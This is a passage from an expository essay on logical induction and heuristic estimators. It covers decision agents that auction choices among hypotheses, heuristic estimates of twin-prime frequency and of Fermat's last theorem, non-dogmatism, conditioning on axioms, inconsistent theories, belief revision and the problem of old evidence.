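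If the agent's estimate is below the hypothesis's promise in infinitely many rounds, the record in those rounds must fall without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a known payment x, which varies from round to round, and a payment equal to the binary digit of pi at position 2^t. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises x. The payment always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can't ignore it forever. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least x. A second hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent's choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits, this hypothesis beats its promise by 0.01 per test on average. Its record rises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 as well. The same reasoning applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

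The estimate therefore ends up at or above the larger of x and 0.5, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. By the first condition, the agent's average reward must be at least as high. If no available method predicts the digits, the agent can achieve this only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A third hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.9 falls short by an average of 0.4 per test, so the agent may ignore it most of the time.

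### An auction for the agent's next choice

The main theorem is that a program can meet both conditions for any sequence of decisions. In every round, the program holds an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account and can't bid more than its balance. The highest bidder pays its bid, makes the agent's choice, and collects the reward. A hypothesis that keeps bidding more than it collects runs out of money, while one that collects at least what it bids loses nothing by winning.

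Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. In one version, hypothesis i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that was unlucky early on can always be tested again. But the combined allowance per round shrinks toward zero, so bad hypotheses can do less and less damage. After a million rounds, the third hypothesis has received about 1.6 in total and can't have lost more than that.

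The agent needs much less computation than the 2016 market. If every hypothesis runs within a time limit g(t), the agent needs time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as one likes. A second theorem shows that, except in trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a time limit must itself take longer than that limit.

Like the theorems about logical inductors, these results concern the long run, so the agent may turn down the 0.6 for the first million rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues write that no theory could determine the right odds for betting on Goldbach's conjecture in practice, and that they aim only for an agent that learns to choose well.

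### What changes when the reasoner has to choose

In the 2016 market, the deductive process settles a sentence regardless of who bet on it, so thousands of traders can learn from one theorem. But an agent that chooses among options gets evidence only about the option it took. Testing a hypothesis that predicts a payoff of 0.9 for a digit may mean giving up a certain payoff of 0.6. Tests are therefore scarce, and the auction determines which hypothesis is tested next.

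Several of the market's properties have counterparts here. If one option always gives at least a certain reward, and an efficient program can identify both the option and that amount, the agent learns to get at least that much on average. If efficient programs cannot predict an option's rewards, which average 0.5, the agent learns to average at least 0.5, even if the rewards are fixed digits.

The agent can also handle options whose rewards depend on its own behavior. Suppose the first option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its program would know its own choice and then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The bounded agent gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, while the hypothesis that recommends the first always predicts its reward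 correctly. The agent therefore learns to take the first option almost always. In a similar puzzle, a sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents, and a logical inductor sets the price very close to 50 cents. The agent doesn't need to balance its choices in this way, because the theory doesn't consider what the second option would have given.

In 2017, Garrabrant pointed out an obstacle to a seemingly simpler design, in which an agent consults a logical inductor and picks the option with the highest expected reward. The agent would need beliefs about what would happen if it took an option that it doesn't in fact take, and no outcome ever settles a bet on that. Occasional random choices would solve the problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require randomness. They conjecture that a logical inductor with random or pseudorandom choices could be used to build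 one of their agents.

The agent in the new theory produces only one estimate for each decision, whereas the market gives a probability for every sentence. The agent's estimates on logically related problems also don't have to be coherent with each other. The paper leaves open whether a modified definition would restore coherence.

They also consider two such agents playing a game against each other. The agents can learn to cooperate in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. More generally, their play can come as close as one likes to any pattern that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves with a fixed move. So many patterns meet this condition that the theorem does little to predict which one two given agents will reach. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still presents logical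 induction as one way for a program to judge, before it has a proof, what an unfamiliar program will do.

### Which question to work on next

The definition allows an option to be a piece of reasoning, such as "spend this round looking for a counterexample". But the agent tries to maximize only the current round's reward, so it would assign little value to a lemma that becomes useful a hundred rounds later, unless that reward already accounted for the later use.

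*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) deals more directly with the choice of questions. It tries to explain why mathematicians say that checking a special case was informative, even though in information theory a fixed computation on some data can't add information about those data. Its proposed answer is that the check reduces uncertainty about a conjecture. A mathematician has a network of confidences in connected statements, looks for side questions whose answers would tell her most about the conjecture, tries to answer them, and revises the network.

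For example, suppose she gives a conjecture a probability of 50 per cent and can check one of two cases, where a failure in either would refute it. If the conjecture is false, the first case still has a 90 per cent chance of holding and the second a 50 per cent chance. Finding that the first case holds would raise the conjecture's probability to only about 53 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent for the second. If both checks take equally long, she should start with the second. The 2016 market has no step that makes this comparison.

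### Counting twin primes without a proof

The other problem was that prices come without reasons. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, studied estimates that change in response to arguments. They started from a habit of mathematicians, who treat two events with no known connection as independent and multiply their probabilities, but are ready to revise the result if a connection turns up.

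About 1 in 230 numbers near 10^100 is prime. If we treat the primality of x and x + 2 as independent, we can estimate that both are prime with frequency 1/230 × 1/230, or about 1 in 53,000, when x is near 10^100.

Someone then points out that a prime of this size is odd, so x + 2 is odd too. Odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general, so the estimate doubles. The next argument is that a large prime x leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, equally often, and x + 2 is divisible by 3 if the remainder is 1. So x + 2 avoids being divisible by 3 half the time, while an arbitrary number does so two thirds of the time. The estimate must therefore be multiplied by 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 3/4. Division by each larger prime gives a similar but smaller correction.

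| Argument added | Effect on the estimate | Estimated frequency of twin primes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 in 53,000 |
| Division by 2 | × 2 | 1 in 26,500 |
| Division by 3 | × 3/4 | 1 in 35,300 |
| Division by 5 | × 15/16 | 1 in 37,700 |
| Division by 7 | × 35/36 | 1 in 38,800 |
| Division by all larger primes | × 0.966 | 1 in 40,200 |

The final estimate is about 30 per cent higher than the first. The same reasoning gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1, because the expected number of pairs below N increases without limit as N grows.

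New arguments can still lower that probability. The first step, applied to x and x + 1, also gives 1 in 53,000 and infinitely many pairs with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, and the estimate for large numbers falls to zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the probability as a measure of uncertainty due to chance, not of the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. A Bayesian who had assigned probability 1 could never lower it by conditioning, but a heuristic estimate can fall because one recalculates it from a larger set of arguments.

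Their longest example is Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. For n = 4, the first estimate gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists. Checking that there is no solution with a = 6 and b at most 6 lowers this to 2.3 per cent. Multiplying a solution by any positive whole number gives another solution, so solutions for different values of a are not independent. Taking this into account lowers the estimate to 1.4 per cent. Considering how fourth powers are spaced then raises it to 1.7 per cent, and considering their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent. Checking more small cases soon makes the estimated chance very small.

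For n = 3, the first estimate is that a solution almost certainly exists. A search up to a million should find about three solutions but finds none, an outcome that had a probability of roughly 5 per cent. A much harder argument then shows that every large solution would require a smaller one to exist. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, so the probability falls from 1 to 0. People found this argument centuries before anyone proved the full theorem.

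### Arguments and track records

A heuristic estimator is a program that would do this kind of revision automatically. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of formal arguments, and outputs a best estimate of the expression's value. It resembles a proof checker, except that it gives an estimate even when the arguments don't settle the question. It doesn't look for arguments, so someone else still has to decide what to think about.

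In the 2016 market, the fact about division by 3 can affect a price only through a trader whose program uses it, and the size of the effect depends on that trader's funds. In the earlier toy market, the 30-cent trader gained influence by doing well on other sentences. That record may be a good reason to trust it, but doesn't explain why 30 cents is the right price for the sentence in question. With a heuristic estimator, one can see exactly what the argument about 3 contributed by removing it from the set, which returns the estimate from 1 in 35,300 to 1 in 26,500.

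Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor wouldn't automatically raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture on encountering the argument about twin primes. They consider this a limitation. The inductor would learn to give weight to such arguments only after they had led to good predictions elsewhere, though they add that mathematicians also trust this style of reasoning largely because it has worked. A heuristic estimator needs a standard of validity from the start. The market has the advantage of not needing one, since a kind of argument that keeps failing loses influence.

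Nobody had such a standard in 2022. The authors listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- It estimates a known constant correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so that a proof that a quantity is at least 0 rules out a negative estimate.
- It ignores irrelevant arguments.
- It gives the same answer if someone repeats the arguments or changes their order.
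- It treats quantities as independent until an argument connects them.

They knew of no estimator with all six.

Even an ideal estimator could be misled by sound arguments. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof makes the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can mislead the estimator deliberately, much like the troll who shows a Bayesian mathematician only true theorems.

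### Corrections that nobody should foresee

If an estimator can predict its next correction, it should make that correction now. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) tried to formalize this requirement in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

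Write G(Y | S) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments S. If S contains all the arguments in a smaller set R, the requirement they call iterated estimation is

G( G(Y | S) | R ) = G(Y | R).

Given only the first proof, the estimator's current estimate is 90.5, and its expected estimate after the second proof should also be 90.5. This corresponds to the "no expected net update" property of logical inductors, except that there the future estimate is made on a later day, and here it is made with a larger set of arguments.

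A second requirement, error orthogonality, is that the estimator shouldn't be able to predict its later error from any estimate that uses the same arguments or fewer. This rules out the reasoner in the earlier example who expects to "react insanely" to the truth about A, because she could predict her later error from her later price.

An estimator might meet the first requirement by a trick, detecting any request to estimate its own later output and repeating its current estimate. Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow instead from the way the estimator handles expressions in general. A logical inductor has a version of the property without this trick, but only approximately and in the limit.

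They then tried requiring the errors to average out over a collection of similar problems, and tested this on two cases. In the first, which concerns products of correlated random quantities, even finding a suitable estimator of a simple kind is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. In the second, they estimated the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries. An estimator that met the requirement sometimes gave negative answers for matrices with only positive entries, although their permanents are always positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

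### Circuits and neural networks

Progress has been easier on narrower problems, such as estimating how often a circuit of logical gates outputs 1 when its inputs are random. In an example from *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, the last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does, and each of those outputs 1 with probability 3/8. If the two were independent, the answer would be 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47 per cent. But they share an input, and the true answer is 25 per cent. An estimator can keep track of such connections, but the best general method in the 2022 paper often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1. Eric Neyman continued the work on circuits in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), looking mainly at how an estimator's results could add up correctly and also respect proofs.

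Researchers usually estimate a neural network's average output by sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, instead calculates an estimate without any sampling. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are simple networks in which each layer of units feeds the next. The paper shows mathematically and by experiment that the calculation is substantially more efficient than sampling for wide networks of this kind.

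The result applies to untrained networks with random weights. For this class, it supports a broader conjecture that Neyman and others made in 2025, that analyzing a system's structure can always estimate its behavior at least as well as any other method. The result is still far from an estimator that could take any new argument about the twin primes and revise its answer by the right amount.

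## Which assumptions can be re-examined and which are fixed

A logical inductor leaves more to others than a heuristic estimator does, which relies on someone else to supply its arguments. The inductor's designer chooses the language, the source of theorems, the rule that a share pays 1 dollar if its sentence is true, and the class of traders that the market must withstand. Once the market is running, only its prices change, so assumptions can be re-examined only through changes in those prices.

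A logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations keeps revising some of its prices forever, even though each single price settles. Suppose instead that no price changed after day 1,000. The prices on that day would be final, and a final price is 1 dollar exactly when the sentence is a theorem. A program could then decide whether any sentence is provable by looking up its price on day 1,000, but no program can decide this for such a theory.

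### Doubt that no proof will remove

A Bayesian who has given a statement probability 0 or 1 can never change that probability by conditioning. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore wanted to reserve these values for statements that are logically false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The obvious version for mathematics would reserve 0 and 1 for statements that someone has refuted or proved.

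A logical inductor can break this rule on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that for a while assigns probability 1 to the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four. Unlike the Bayesian's probabilities, the market's prices can move away from 0 and 1 again, and in the long run they have to, because a sentence's price converges to 1 only if the theory proves the sentence and to 0 only if the theory refutes it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

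To see why it holds, suppose that the price of an independent sentence A kept falling toward 0. A trader buys one share of A when the price is below 50 cents, a second when it is below 25 cents, a third when it is below 12.5 cents, and so on. Together these purchases cost less than a dollar. The theory never refutes A, so on every day some plausible world makes A true, and in that world each share is worth a dollar. After ten purchases the trader is at least 9 dollars ahead in such a world, and its lead keeps growing, so it would exploit the market. If the price rose toward 1 instead, a trader could sell shares in the same way.

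This trader never collects money, because no proof of A ever appears. Its profit exists only in the plausible worlds where A is true. The remaining doubt about A therefore comes from the payoff rule, which counts an unsettled share at full value in some worlds, not from evidence about A.

Non-dogmatism allows a final price of 3 cents as well as one of 97. A second theorem, on "Occam bounds", gives a minimum that depends on how simple the sentence is. If the theory does not refute A, then

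final price of A ≥ C × 2^(−κ(A)),

where κ(A) is the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print A, and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. If the theory does not prove A, the final price is below 1 by at least the same amount. Describing a sentence with 20 more bits lowers its minimum by a factor of about a million. These bounds are very loose. Even if C were 1, a sentence that takes 30 bits to describe could settle at a ten-millionth of a cent.

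### Whole theories and unused symbols

Many theories have infinitely many axioms, and such a theory can have probability 0 even if each axiom has a positive probability. If a market gave each axiom an independent probability of 50 per cent, the probability that the first ten were all true would be about 1 in 1,000, and the probability that every axiom was true would be 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a stronger result, uniform non-dogmatism. For any sequence of sentences that a program can list and that is consistent with the market's theory, there is a single positive number ε such that every sentence in the sequence has a final price of at least ε.

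One example is a market whose theory contains only the laws of logic, in a language with a symbol ∈ about which the theory has no axioms. The nth sentence in a sequence states that ∈ satisfies the first n axioms of ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians usually work. If ZFC is consistent, the final prices of all these sentences are at least some fixed ε > 0. The market therefore gives a positive probability to ZFC as a whole, although its own theory includes none of the ZFC axioms.

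An unused symbol can also acquire an empirical use. Suppose the language contains symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that no axiom mentions, and someone decides that bₙ will stand for "the sun rises on day n". Let qₙ be the final price of "b₁ and b₂ and … and bₙ". As n grows, qₙ never rises, and it never falls below ε. The ratio of each q to the one before, which is the probability of another sunrise given all the earlier ones, must therefore approach 1. If ε is 0.001, the ratio can be 0.9 or less at most 65 times, because 0.9⁶⁶ is below 0.001. The final prices therefore include the ordinary inductive inference from past sunrises to the next one, without any axiom about the sun.

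A more general theorem compares these prices with Solomonoff induction, which predicts sequences of 0s and 1s with a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses. The final price of any finite sequence of 0s and 1s is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the mixture gives it. The reverse is false, because the mixture gives probability 0 to the set of all complete extensions of Peano arithmetic, whereas a logical inductor gives it a positive probability. Trying to learn arithmetic by conditioning the mixture on one more axiom each day would therefore mean dividing by probabilities that shrink to zero.

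The theorems assume that a program can list everything the market takes as given. Observations of the world may not meet this condition. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could build a logical inductor that receives a random bit every day, but don't cover that case in the paper.

### Supposing an axiom and releasing it

The final price of an independent sentence is above zero, so one can divide by it. The price of B given A is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A. Replacing every price in a logical inductor with its price given A produces a logical inductor for the theory with A added as an axiom. This theorem, called closure under conditioning, also covers adding one axiom a day from an efficiently computable list. One can therefore get a market for Peano arithmetic by starting with a market that has only the laws of logic and conditioning it on the axioms of arithmetic.

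On early days these conditional prices can be absurd. If "A and B" costs 12 cents while A costs 1 cent, dividing the first price by the second gives 1,200 per cent. The definition therefore caps conditional prices at 100 per cent, and the market avoids such mistakes in the long run.

Suppose a mathematician isn't sure whether to accept an axiom A, and leaves it as an undecided sentence with a price of 0.6. Another sentence B has a price of 0.9 given A and 0.2 given "not A". The four possible combinations then have these prices:

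| | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| A false | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

The price of B is now 0.62. If she adopts A as a working assumption, she can use 0.9, the price of B given A. If the price of A falls to 0.3, the price of B falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, as long as the two conditional prices stay the same. If the deductive process refutes A, the price of B falls to 0.2. In this example, re-examining an axiom in the market also changes a belief that depended on it.

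The market can re-examine an assumption A only because A has a price and is not on the list of released theorems. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. One can therefore use a single market over ZFC to calculate one logical inductor for set theory with the hypothesis and another for set theory with its negation. Someone who no longer wants to assume the hypothesis can return to the original prices. But if the deductive process releases the hypothesis as a theorem, its price goes to a dollar and the market cannot later drop the assumption.

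A designer can keep more assumptions open by releasing fewer of them to the market, but this limits the results on introspection and self-trust, which require a theory that can describe computations. If the market starts from the laws of logic alone, those results apply only to prices conditional on arithmetic. The unconditional prices would include doubts that few people have. Even "2 + 2 = 4" would have a final price below a dollar, because logic alone doesn't determine what "2" and "+" mean.

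### Whether the axioms are consistent

A reasoner who relies on a set of axioms should want to know whether they lead to a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any given length, it can prove that none of its proofs of that length or shorter ends in a contradiction, because checking them takes only a finite search. Provability induction therefore applies, however quickly the lengths grow. For large n, the market on day n assigns a probability close to 1 to the statement that no proof of at most Ack(n, n) symbols ends in a contradiction, where Ack is the Ackermann function.

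The same is true of any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even one stronger than the market's own. For example, if ZFC is consistent, a market over Peano arithmetic comes to treat it as reliable in this limited sense.

Garrabrant and colleagues call these two theorems "unimpressive" on their own, because a program that treated every theory as consistent until someone found a contradiction would also satisfy them. Such a program would also accept an inconsistent theory for a very long time. A logical inductor does better when an efficient program produces a sequence of inconsistent theories. Its price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n approaches a dollar, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found by then.

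This theorem requires every theory in the sequence to be inconsistent, but a real list of proposed axioms would probably be mixed. Suppose a tenth of the theories on a list contain a contradiction of at most 2^(2^n) symbols, and no efficient method can tell which ones. A long enough search would settle each case, so the theorem on pseudorandom sequences applies, and the market eventually prices "the nth theory has such a contradiction" at about 10 cents. For a single inconsistent theory, such as the system in which Russell found a contradiction in 1902, the theorems guarantee only that the price of "this theory is inconsistent" eventually approaches a dollar.

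The full consistency of the market's own axioms is independent of those axioms, so its price settles somewhere between 0 and 1. If it settles at 0.6 for a market over Peano arithmetic, the market assigns a 40 per cent probability to its axioms being contradictory, while the price of everything they prove still approaches 1. Even conditional on Peano arithmetic being inconsistent, its theorems remain almost certain. This follows from closure under conditioning, because adding "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to the axioms of Peano arithmetic gives another consistent theory, which has all the old theorems.

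These prices are formally acceptable, since the inconsistency claim is true in some models of Peano arithmetic. But a mathematician who thought it 40 per cent likely that her axioms were contradictory would surely trust their consequences less. A logical inductor can't lose confidence in theorems in this way, because every released theorem is true in every plausible world.

### When released theorems contradict each other

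In proving the properties of logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the axioms are consistent. The definition of exploitation implies that without this assumption, the criterion has no force at all:

1. Suppose the axioms are contradictory. On some day m, the released theorems then contradict each other under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For instance, the deductive process may have released both A and "not A".
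2. No assignment of true and false can respect all of these theorems, so from day m on there are no plausible worlds.
3. A trader exploits the market only if its net worth has no upper limit, judged by all plausible worlds over all days. Only days 1 to m − 1 now count.
4. On each of those days the trader bought and sold a finite number of shares, so its net worth over that period has an upper limit.
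5. No trader can therefore exploit the market, whatever its prices are.

Every market then meets the criterion, including one that prices every sentence at 50 cents forever, so the criterion doesn't require prices to change in response to the contradiction.

The 2016 algorithm has no procedure for this case either. Budgeter calculates how far to shrink an order by comparing the plausible worlds, and a contradiction would leave none to compare. A programmer would have to add a rule, such as the one Garrabrant considered in September 2016, which sets all prices to 0 forever once a contradiction appears. Such a rule lets the reasoner stop but doesn't help find the faulty axiom.

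A false theorem that causes no contradiction would be harder to notice. Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a faulty proof checker releases the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic will never prove anything that contradicts this sentence. The market's price for it goes to a dollar and stays there, and a trader who sells it can only lose money, even though the sentence is false.

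The same argument limits what one can learn by supposing something that turns out to be false. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that mathematicians can give sensible answers about impossible cases. They may say, for instance, that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular, because of how the theorem was proved. One could ask a logical inductor for prices given that the theorem is false. But in a theory that proves Fermat's last theorem, adding its negation creates a contradiction, so any conditional prices pass the test. The price of the supposition and the price of the supposition together with its consequence both approach 0, and the criterion does not constrain their ratio.

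The AGM axioms, published in 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, describe how a reasoner can give up a belief. The reasoner accepts a set of statements and everything that follows from them, without assigning probabilities. Suppose she accepts A and "if A then B", and therefore B, and then learns that B is false. Under the axioms, her new set must contain "not B", be consistent, and include only statements that she already accepted or can derive from the new information. She therefore has to drop either A or "if A then B". The axioms don't determine which, so she also needs to rank her beliefs by how reluctant she is to lose them.

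A logical inductor's response to the same situation depends on which statements the deductive process has released. If it has released both A and "if A then B", then "not B" leaves no plausible worlds. If it has released only "if A then B", and A has a price of 60 cents, then "not B" refutes A and the price of A goes to 0. The designer in effect supplies a ranking with two levels, in which the inductor can never give up a released theorem.

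A more cautious designer could use unused symbols to leave the axioms open to doubt. Let r₁ stand for "the first axiom is correct" and r₂ for "the second axiom is correct". When a proof of a theorem B uses both axioms, the deductive process releases "if r₁ and r₂, then B" instead of B itself. If the two axioms imply both B and "not B", the contradiction refutes only "r₁ and r₂", and plausible worlds remain in which one axiom is wrong.

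Suppose that r₁ had a price of 0.9 and r₂ a price of 0.6, and that the market treated them as independent. The contradiction rules out the case in which both are correct, which had a probability of 0.54. That leaves 0.36 for r₁ alone, 0.06 for r₂ alone and 0.04 for neither. Conditioning lowers r₁ to 0.36/0.46, or about 78 per cent, and r₂ to 0.06/0.46, or about 13 per cent. Most of the revision falls on the less trusted axiom, as it would under an AGM ranking. A logical inductor doesn't have to follow these numbers, but its final prices must rule out both axioms being correct.

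The drawback is that the market never becomes certain of anything that depends on the two axioms. If there is no contradiction, r₁ and r₂ are independent sentences, so their final prices are below a dollar, as is B's, unless the process can prove B another way. The record of which axioms each proof used is also still permanent, and a mistake in it could produce a contradiction that the market can't recover from.

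### New hypotheses

AGM revision removes beliefs, whereas theories of growing awareness describe how to add hypotheses. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, which preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses when new ones are added. Steele and Stefánsson object to this rule and developed their own account of reasoning with unknown possibilities in 2021.

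A logical inductor's language contains every sentence from the start, so no sentence is ever strictly new to it. But in the 2016 algorithm, a sentence that no trader has yet considered has a price of zero, much like a possibility that hasn't occurred to anyone.

Suppose that traders have considered only two outputs for a program, with "the output is 0" at 33 cents and "the output is 1" at 67. A new trader then buys "the output is 2" until it costs 25 cents. If exactly one of the three must be true, together they now cost 25 cents too much, and another trader can profit by selling one share of each. If the three prices respond equally to these sales, each falls by about 8 cents:

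| | Before | Reverse Bayesianism | Toy market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is 0 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Output is 1 | 67 | 50 | 58 |
| Output is 2 | 0 | 25 | 17 |

Reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio between the first two outputs at 1 to 2, but in the toy market it becomes 1 to 2.3. A logical inductor has no rule that preserves such ratios. Steele and Stefánsson also allow such ratios to change, but they had in mind a new idea that bears on the evidence for the old ones, whereas here the change results from how prices respond to trading.

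### Old evidence

When a new theory explains a fact that people already knew, the fact seems to count in the theory's favor. Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesians have trouble explaining this. If the known fact E has probability 1, then P(H given E) equals P(H) for any hypothesis H, so E can't support H. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a perfect Bayesian would never need such support, because she would have been tracking how well every possible hypothesis fits the evidence all along. Human beings think of good hypotheses late, and then have to go back over the evidence.

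In 1983, Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested that solving the problem of logical omniscience might help explain how evidence that is already known can support a theory. On this view, what Einstein learned in 1915 was that his theory entailed the known orbit of Mercury. Suppose a reasoner gives the theory a probability of 0.2, and gives the entailment a probability of 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. When she learns that the entailment holds, the theory's probability rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or one third. Ellery Eells later found flaws in Garber's arguments. But a logical inductor at least allows this kind of change, because it can be uncertain about an entailment that nobody has worked out.

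This calculation works only for a theory that already has a probability. A theory that nobody had thought of is harder to handle. In the 2016 algorithm, it resembles a trader that has just joined the pool. When trader 30 joins on day 30, the algorithm treats it as having made no trades on the first 29 days, even if its method would have earned or lost 500 dollars in that time.

The trader's program can still use earlier prices and theorems to calculate how well its method would have done, and place larger orders if the results are good. But however good they are, Budgeter limits the trader's losses to the same amounts as before, and the trader's weight in the pool remains 2^−30.

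A trader that joined earlier might spend each day running other programs for a limited number of steps, checking which would have predicted the known theorems, and betting on what the best of them predict next. Such a trader can be efficient, so the pool eventually includes it. If theories that fit old evidence usually go on to predict well, this trader becomes rich, and from then on a good new theory can influence prices as soon as the trader finds it.

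However, this trader would have to allow for luck, because among a million programs that guess at random, about one will agree with any 20 yes-or-no facts. A trader that followed every program that matched would lose money, but one that required more evidence when there were more candidates might do well. The market would then learn from experience how much old evidence should count. Nothing guarantees that it would learn this quickly, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's handling of old evidence as "interesting but unclear".

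### The rules of the bets

The payoff rule can't change while the market runs, and under that rule every plausible world makes "A or not A" true for every A. Intuitionists, who reject parts of classical logic, accept "A or not A" only if there is a way to prove one of the two. Market prices can't express this doubt, because a trader would profit from any lasting discount on "A or not A". The market can price the arithmetical claim that a certain formula is provable in intuitionistic logic, but it applies classical logic to that claim as well.

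The designer also chooses the limit on traders' computing time, and it can't be raised partway through to admit slower traders. The influence of each permitted trader does change, and this comes close to re-examining an assumption. For example, the market might at first rely heavily on a trader that treats the even-numbered and odd-numbered cases of a problem alike. If the cases differ, that trader loses money and others take its place, so the market no longer relies on an assumption that was never stated as a sentence.

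Some such assumptions can't be stated in the language at all. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can define truth for all sentences of arithmetic. A market over Peano arithmetic may therefore have no sentence that means "everything this trader buys is true" if the trader buys sentences of unlimited complexity. The market can still price each purchase separately, and it can come to rely on the trader because the trader makes money. A logical inductor can therefore revise an assumption about a trader's reliability even when no sentence in its language expresses that assumption.

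### Whether a logical inductor can form new concepts

Mathematicians often make progress by defining new concepts. A defined word doesn't let a language state anything new, because one can always replace the word with its definition, but the replacement can be very long. If each definition uses the previous one twice, writing out the 50th in full takes about 10^15 copies of the first. A trader has to write its orders within its time limit, so it may be unable to bet on statements about a concept unless it has a short name for that concept.

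A trader can introduce such a name itself if the language has unused symbols. Let d be one of these symbols and D the sentence that defines it. The trader can bet on sentences of the form "if D, then d has this property". The theory proves such a sentence exactly when it proves the version with the definition written out. With 50 definitions, the trader lists all 50 after "if", and the sentence stays short. If the concept helps the trader find patterns that others miss, the trader earns money and the concept gains influence over prices. This seems close to what mathematicians do when they adopt a useful definition.

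Every one of these bets is still on a sentence that the language contained from the first day. The designer supplied the unused symbols and the rules for combining them, and the traders only found a use for some of those symbols. But with enough unused symbols, the language can state any ordinary theory whose axioms a program can list, and by uniform non-dogmatism each such theory has a positive probability if it is consistent with the axioms already in force. For mathematics, I therefore think the fixed language is a weaker restriction than the fixed list of theorems.

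For observations of the world, the objection is more serious. In the sunrise example, a person decided that bₙ would stand for a sunrise on day n. Suppose instead that the symbols record a thermometer's readings in whole degrees, but the important pattern shows up only in tenths. Traders can use unused symbols to represent hidden quantities and bet on how those quantities relate to the readings, but they can't replace the thermometer or ask for the next reading in tenths.
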